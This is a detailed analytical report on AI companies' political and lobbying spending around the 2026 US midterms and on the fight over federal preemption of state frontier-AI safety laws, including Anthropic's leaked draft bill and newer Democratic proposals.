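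The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but the gifts may still increase how much the nonprofit can spend on campaigns. Tax law is commonly read as requiring that less than half of such a group's spending be political. If Public First Action spent $60 million from other donors, it could put just under $30 million into elections. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, the limit would rise to just under $50 million. The line between political and educational spending is also unclear. For example, Public First Action ran an ad that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad does not necessarily count as political activity.

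Anthropic's staff can give to super PACs without this restriction. Dario Amodei gave Public First's super PACs $1 million, and other employees gave about $2.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Anthropic also set up a conventional company PAC in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Meta concentrated on state elections. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. The website *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) had found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees as of June 22, though state legislators may have noticed the announcements.

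### Gifts to the president's super PAC

The Brockmans gave a separate $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, in September 2025. This was nearly a quarter of what the group raised between July 1 and December 22 (Schouten, 2026, *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*). Greg Brockman had never before given a campaign more than about $2,700 (Lubin, *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs and relatives of criminals*). Alexander Karp of Palantir gave MAGA Inc. $1 million in December 2024.

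Brockman said the couple wanted to support American innovation and "constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector". OpenAI executives had criticized state AI laws, and three months after the couple's gift, Trump signed an order that tried to block them. This timing fits the view that companies are buying policy, but the White House had published its plan to speed up AI development in July, before the gift.

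MAGA Inc.'s money did little for Republican candidates. It spent $30.1 million against James Talarico, a Democrat who still won a Senate seat in Texas. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* shows that only 1 percent of the group's general-election spending in decided races was on the winning side. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on December 3, shows that it paid out $170.7 million between October 15 and November 23 and had $3.5 million left. Most of its money went to things other than House and Senate races, since its reported spending for and against those candidates came to only $44.1 million over the whole cycle.

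These defeats may not matter much to a donor who mainly wanted Trump's goodwill. Trump could see who had given to MAGA Inc. long before anyone voted, and he remains president until January 2029.

### Payments through two Delaware companies

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were hiding whom they paid. Think Big had sent $6.5 million, or 97 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had sent about $4.1 million, or 94 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Both used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website.

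Super PACs must name the recipients of their payments. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies only passed money on to the firms that made and placed the ads, and that the super PACs should have named those firms. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television production, text messages, website services and banking fees. That is an odd range for a new company whose only other client identified in the complaint is American Mission's own state committee in Florida.

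The super PACs denied wrongdoing and said they had followed the law, according to Bloomberg (2026). The FEC has not ruled on the complaint because it has lacked a quorum since before the complaint arrived. The filings name the super PACs' donors, and the complaint concerns their suppliers. Suppliers' names also matter because a firm that works for both a super PAC and a candidate could pass plans between them.

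### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a stronger version than the one Hochul signed. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first major target as he ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary would effectively decide the race.

Leading the Future's early ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies technology to immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of that work, and pointed out that a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future. Public First's ads praised him for writing the RAISE Act, so this was one of the few races in which voters heard about AI regulation from an AI super PAC.

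The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, about $8.2 million against him and $13.2 million for him, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, apparently because it included other groups. One of these, Dream NYC, got most of its money from an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety.

Bores came a close second on June 23. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. He told supporters that he would not take his cues "from either of you", meaning the two AI companies. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat did not go to an ally.

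It is hard to say whether the attack ads caused Bores's defeat. His side spent more and still lost, and the campaign against him made him much better known. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible, but the evidence is weak because a group with an unpopular cause has good reason not to boast. In a report reposted by the advocacy group Encode, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", since it had shown how much money the safety movement could raise.

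### Primary wins and general-election losses

By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet run, according to CNBC. Public First had won every race except Bores's. The table shows some of the larger or more closely watched races, mostly from White's tracker.

| Race | What the networks did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
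| Illinois's 2nd district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| Illinois's 8th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
| North Carolina's 4th district, Democratic primary | Public First spent $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina Senate, general election | Leading the Future's network spent $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |

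The win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because the networks often backed candidates who were already likely to win. Before Louisiana's Republican Senate runoff, for example, Leading the Future supported Julia Letlow, who had Trump's endorsement and was the frontrunner, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Both networks backed Kevin Hern, the frontrunner in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, so a win there could raise both their win rates.

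Direct gifts to candidates have the same problem. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who received money from AI companies or executives but no help from AI super PACs. Eleven won in November, all in races that the Cook Political Report had rated likely or solid for their party. In North Carolina's Senate race, donors from the industry gave $99,500 to the Democrat, Roy Cooper, and $37,000 to the Republican, Michael Whatley, so they would have supported the winner whichever of the two won.

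The networks spent much less after the primaries. In an analysis published five days before the vote, Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats that seemed safe. Roughly half went to Graham, whose state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. She was already in trouble when the money arrived, and Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

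American Mission's candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Flint had won his primary by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 on ads. His opponent, Al Olszewski, complained that he "got crushed" by the money. But Trump had endorsed Flint, and the 30-point margin suggests Flint might have won without the ads.

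Both networks also had successes in November. In Florida, Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat Leading the Future had supported in the primary, defeated Scott Singer, a Republican Public First had backed. Many of the candidates the networks had helped through primaries in safe seats won easily.

Some donors were disappointed before the general election. Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

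### Whether the money failed because voters dislike AI

Judging by polls, voters would probably dislike the industry's agenda. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by the Los Angeles Times, 58 percent of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Carson cites polling in which more than 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. In November, voters also restricted data centers in nearly all the local ballot measures about them.

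Democrats used this mood in their campaigns. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat in 2024, won a Senate seat in Ohio after talking about voters' unease with data centers. Manny Rutinel, who made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign, won a House seat in Colorado. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, said that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

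But Republicans without AI money also did badly. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took Senate seats in five states that Trump had carried by double digits, including South Carolina, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. Graham, Flint and Buckhout might all have lost even without Leading the Future. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost too. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of AI regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than other Republicans, but nobody has shown that they did.

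Many voters also probably did not know who had paid for ads that never mentioned AI. Fairshake had avoided talking about crypto when that strategy seemed to be working, so avoiding AI does not prove that the strategists feared voters. The public was already skeptical of AI in the spring, when most of Leading the Future's candidates won their primaries.

The networks' retreat from contested races is better evidence that AI had become a political liability. Fairshake's candidates had won three Senate and nine House battlegrounds in 2024, whereas Leading the Future mostly stayed out of such races in 2026. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated the data center boom. Leading the Future's explanation is that money has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. Both are plausible,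 but the second does not explain why the group spent $5 million on Graham in October.

### Whether the money frightened lawmakers who were never targeted

A super PAC can lose most of its races and still influence Congress if members avoid offending it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said early in 2026 that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model", referring to Fairshake's. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News before the general election that the spending was "absolutely working" and would produce results in the new Congress. Both men want stricter rules, which may give them reason to emphasize the danger, but they also talk to many people in Washington.

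Public First's experience gives this idea some indirect support. Transformer argued that the mistaken belief about Anthropic's money gave politicians cover to support regulation, even though nobody could spend that money on their campaigns. A reputation for wealth that can reassure allies can presumably also frighten opponents.

Some evidence also suggests that the threat was not very effective. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a seat in the state Senate. After the November results, Representative Greg Casar urged House Democrats to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas.

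These examples don't show whether the spending intimidated lawmakers, because those who were frightened would have stayed silent. Public First's spending also makes the effect harder to judge, since lawmakers who feared an attack could hope for its help.

A researcher could compare retiring members of Congress, who no longer need to worry about attack ads, with similar members who planned to run again. Suppose 30 percent of each group supported independent tests of frontier models before Leading the Future started in August 2025. If support then fell to 15 percent among members seeking re-election but stayed at 30 percent among those retiring, fear of the super PAC would be a good explanation. Staff emails about dropped bills would strengthen that explanation, especially if they mentioned Bores.

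The claim about voters needs a different test. Researchers could show a super PAC's ad to three randomly chosen groups of voters, telling the first group nothing about who paid for it, the second that AI investors did, and the third that another industry did. If support for the candidate fell most in the second group, voters would be reacting to AI in particular and not just to corporate money. Researchers could then use election returns to check whether AI-backed Republicans did worse than other Republicans in similar districts.

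Both claims could be true, since an unpopular industry can still frighten a politician who expects a close primary. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, so members of the new Congress will have to decide what to do about AI knowing that the group could target them next.

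## Whether lobbying won the industry the federal law it wanted

Leading the Future backed candidates partly because it wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Preemption is a good test of the industry's influence because much of the industry wanted it, the president supported it and his party controlled both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law.

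### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, put a measure in that summer's budget bill to withhold federal funds from states that enforced AI regulations during the next 10 years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered an amendment to remove it (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 in July. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. But the measure failed even though eight large technology companies had spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Amelia Minkin of Issue One.

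That fall Trump asked Congress to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed the ban as a gift to large technology companies. Congress passed the defense bill without the ban.

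Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. DeSantis replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He was right that the order could not repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost funds might persuade a state to change one.

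The administration was slow to carry out its threats. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* noted that the Justice Department had set up the task force in January 2026 but the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws had stalled. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC did not have the power to do this.

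Colorado is the best example of a state that gave way. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged its 2024 AI Act in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC complained that the new law lacked many of the old one's safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it.

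Meanwhile, the White House again sought a law from Congress. In its March 2026 framework, it said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still protect children, punish fraud and decide where data centers go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, it would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

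*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups objected to its preemption of state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it overrode state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written.

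Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption of state law before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would have barred states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but would have preserved their powers over privacy, child safety and consumer protection. Rep. Trahan's office says this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

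Cruz's moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting any federal safety rules in return. A year later, the leading House bill included audits, incident reports and fines. Supporters therefore had to offer much more than in 2025, and they still did not get preemption.

### What California, New York and Illinois passed meanwhile

States kept legislating while Congress argued. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for Illinois, on the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

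| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

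Companies influenced these laws, though it is easier to find out what they supported than who wrote a particular clause. California's law, SB 53, relies on disclosure partly because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year, saying it had considered the lessons of the earlier attempt, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

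Lau and colleagues wrote at the time that the New York bill sent to Governor Kathy Hochul would have banned companies from releasing "high-risk models". Leading the Future attacked that bill but supported the weaker version that Hochul signed. That looks like a success for the industry, but Hochul could have had her own reasons for preferring a law close to California's.

In Illinois, Anthropic opposed a bill that would have protected developers from liability. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in a statement to Fortune (2026). The company instead backed SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. SB 315 went further than California's or New York's law by requiring audits.

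The state laws also mean that companies that want light rules now need Congress to act. While Congress was deadlocked in 2024, developers faced few specific safety duties. If it does nothing now, they will still face three state laws and possibly more.

### What the companies reported spending on lobbying

The figures below come from quarterly filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
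|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | $13.0 million, without April–June |
| Amazon | Slightly more than in 2025 | $17.9 million | $4.4 million in January–March |
| Google or Alphabet | $14.8 million (Alphabet) | $13.1 million (Google) or $16.6 million (Alphabet) | $2.9 million (Google) or $4.1 million (Alphabet) in January–March |
| Microsoft | $10.3 million | $10.1 million | $2.6 million in January–March |
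| Apple | $7.8 million | $10.0 million | $3.1 million in July–September |
| Nvidia | $640,000 | $6.0 million | $6.0 million in January–September |
| Anthropic | $720,000 | About $3 million | $5.6 million in January–September |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | Nearly $3 million | $3.8 million in January–September |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Bloomberg's figures for Meta, Amazon and Google in 2025. Raw Story reported Issue One's figures for Alphabet and Microsoft, and MacTech's *Apple spent $10 million on federal lobbying in 2025* (2026) covered Apple. The first-quarter 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Tech Oversight. The later 2026 figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, PYMNTS's *AI Companies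 Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and the Argentine news site Infobae.

Lobbying spending grew fastest at Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all started from low levels. Anthropic has reported spending more than OpenAI this year, and in the second quarter it also passed Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Meta still spends far more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

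Small differences between the amounts companies report mean little, because the law lets each company choose which definition of lobbying to use. Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic used the lobbying law's definition and Nvidia used the tax code's. The tax definition can include lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, but it covers fewer federal officials. Two companies that did the same work could therefore report different amounts.

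Analysts also add up the filings differently. A company's own report is supposed to include its payments to outside lobbying firms, which file separate reports, so anyone who adds both counts the same money twice. Double counting may be why the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put third-quarter spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, when the companies' own reports add up to $5.8 million. It may also inflate Nvidia's 2026 figure in the table, since the company's quarterly reports come to only about $4.9 million. The two figures for Google and Alphabet probably differ because Issue One counted more of the parent company's businesses or its outside lobbying firms.

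The filings also reveal little about how hard anyone lobbied for preemption, because a company reports only one sum for the quarter and a list of subjects. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) noted that Meta had lobbied on children's online safety, AI regulation and chip exports, but nobody outside the company can divide its $6.5 million for that quarter among them. The companies' totals also leave out most calls from chief executives and Build American AI's $10 million advertising campaign, which cost more than OpenAI and Anthropic together reported for the first nine months of 2026.

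### Where the companies disagree

In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, OpenAI suggested giving relief from state AI bills to companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government. It has since supported federal requirements for frontier models, but it still prefers one set of national rules to different rules in each state.

Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI would both accept preemption in principle, so they disagree mainly about what Congress should have to offer first.

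Meta has put much of its effort into the states, where it set up committees to support candidates friendly to AI. One committee favors "AI innovation over stringent regulations", Lau and colleagues reported. Export controls probably matter more to Nvidia than state laws, since it sells chips and few of the state safety duties would apply to it directly. Jensen Huang still told reporters in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt, according to CNBC. After his scandal in November 2026, members of both parties tried to add stricter chip controls to the defense bill.

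Smaller companies have their own argument for a national law. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, said that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was laws that require a website to check users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to do so. The example is convincing for consumer services, but it does not justify overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which apply only to very large developers that can afford to comply with both.

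### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not state laws such as those on child safety. Anthropic had said in June that it would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own published framework. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, SB 53, questioned whether the draft met that test, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026).

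Critics objected most to how hard it would be to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available, as Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

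Calvin also argued that the draft would protect the public less than current law does. In June, Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, without asking a judge. Under the draft, Commerce would apparently have needed a court order, and no other federal agency could have suspended a model on its own. State courts and legislatures could not have done so on grounds of catastrophic risk either. Anthropic's experience in June gave it an understandable reason to want a judge involved, but a judge can protect a company from abuse without a test that lists the harms of blocking a model and omits the harms of not blocking it.

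Anthropic's draft used the same threshold as California's SB 53, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses it to define which risks a company must plan for and report. The draft would have required officials to prove to a judge that such a disaster was imminent, which is much harder.

Evaluators would have needed only to register, and Commerce could not have set standards for them or for the models. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Since the draft would also have stopped states from filling the gap, only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. The draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praised its provisions on companies' security and on automated AI research, and Bullock liked its rules giving auditors continuing access to information.

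Anthropic's Anthony Cimino responded two days after the leak. He said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he compared preemption to federal rules on nuclear safety and said it should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He also agreed to reconsider the 50-casualty threshold and to look for ways to stop companies from choosing the most lenient auditor, but still wanted a court to approve any order to block a model.

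*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that David Sacks criticized the draft from the other side, saying its definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. A law can cover too many companies and still do too little about the most dangerous models, so complaints from both sides do not make the draft a sensible compromise.

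### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

The midterm elections gave Democrats a majority in both chambers from January, and the bills changed quickly. Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte's support. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

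| | Who assesses the models | How the government can block one | What happens to stronger state safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who register with Commerce but need no license | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Mostly overridden |
| FRONTIER, July version | Independent organizations that Commerce licenses | The Commerce secretary can act against an imminent catastrophic risk | States could not add duties in three areas |
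| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organizations | Commerce can block dangerous models | Kept |
| MONITOR | Independent organizations | No release without approval | Kept |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce can block a model it finds unacceptably dangerous | Kept |

Under the July text of FRONTIER, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a licensed organization would audit each of the largest developers at least every six months and send its report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the auditor would have another seven to judge the answer. Violations of the bill's transparency and reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day. But the bill sets no binding federal standard for how safe a model must be, so much would depend on the auditors' judgment.

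MONITOR would turn the informal approvals of 2026 into a licensing system. SAFE AI goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Trahan calls her new approach to state laws "floor preemption". A federal floor displaces weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones alone, whereas a ceiling stops states from going further. For example, if Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, as the July version of FRONTIER did, that rule would replace California's 15-day limit, but a state could still demand reports within 24 hours. The stronger law is harder to identify when a state law covers more companies but requires less of each.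 Congress would have to decide who makes that judgment, or companies and states would fight over it in court.

A federal law that set only minimum standards would not give the industry the single rulebook it lobbied for. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trump could veto a bill that leaves strong state laws in place, and Democrats alone do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. If neither side gives way, the state laws will stay in force.

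### Whether rivalry between companies protects the public

Disagreement among the companies has helped supporters of regulation. When some companies said that SB 53 would hold back innovation, California lawmakers could point to a leading developer that was willing to comply. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying while calling for mandatory tests, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action overstated the case when he said, according to Infobae, that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

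Rival developers have a reason to correct each other only where their interests differ, and all of them gain if the government must meet a high standard before it can block a model. The criticism that made Anthropic promise changes came largely from legislators, lawyers and advocacy groups, and only after the draft leaked. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information. Sharing could make models safer, but it could also help companies agree on what to ask of Congress.

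Competition also brings more company lobbyists to Washington. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists employed by six companies in the second quarter of 2026. A lawmaker who hears mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic may settle on a position halfway between theirs and believe it is a compromise with the public. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the industry had badly lost the fight over state laws but little else in regulation had changed, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story. She thought the quarter had been good for the companies overall.

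A single company may also be able to delay a bill. In October 2026 Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been close to proposing an AI safety bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The delay may have served the public if Anthropic was holding out for stronger rules, but it mainly served Anthropic if the company wanted protection from the administration. The senators' drafts and Anthropic's comments on them would show what the company wanted.

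### Who gives regulators evidence

Federal agencies also write rules, and they usually have to ask for public comments first. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues, shows who supplies evidence in those comments. The researchers removed mass mailings and very short submissions from a set of 13,698 comments. They then used language models to find the sources each remaining comment cited, and checked the results against 101 documents marked up by hand.

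For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited more law and government material than individual companies, so companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities. This finding rests on only 117 citations by businesses.

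Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, given how little evidence the companies cite. Their data cannot establish a motive. A company may also describe its own tests without citing anything, which the study would miss. The business group also includes many companies that do not develop AI.

Commenters who supply more evidence do not necessarily have more influence. Earlier research cited in the study found that businesses and other well-funded commenters have a disproportionate effect on final rules. In another study, which covered 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a university's research to defend a decision in court even if the research did not influence that decision.

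Comments also cannot replace information that only developers have. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by making developers send the regulator unredacted copies of safety documents they publish with redactions. Officials could then check what a company says in a private meeting against its own records.
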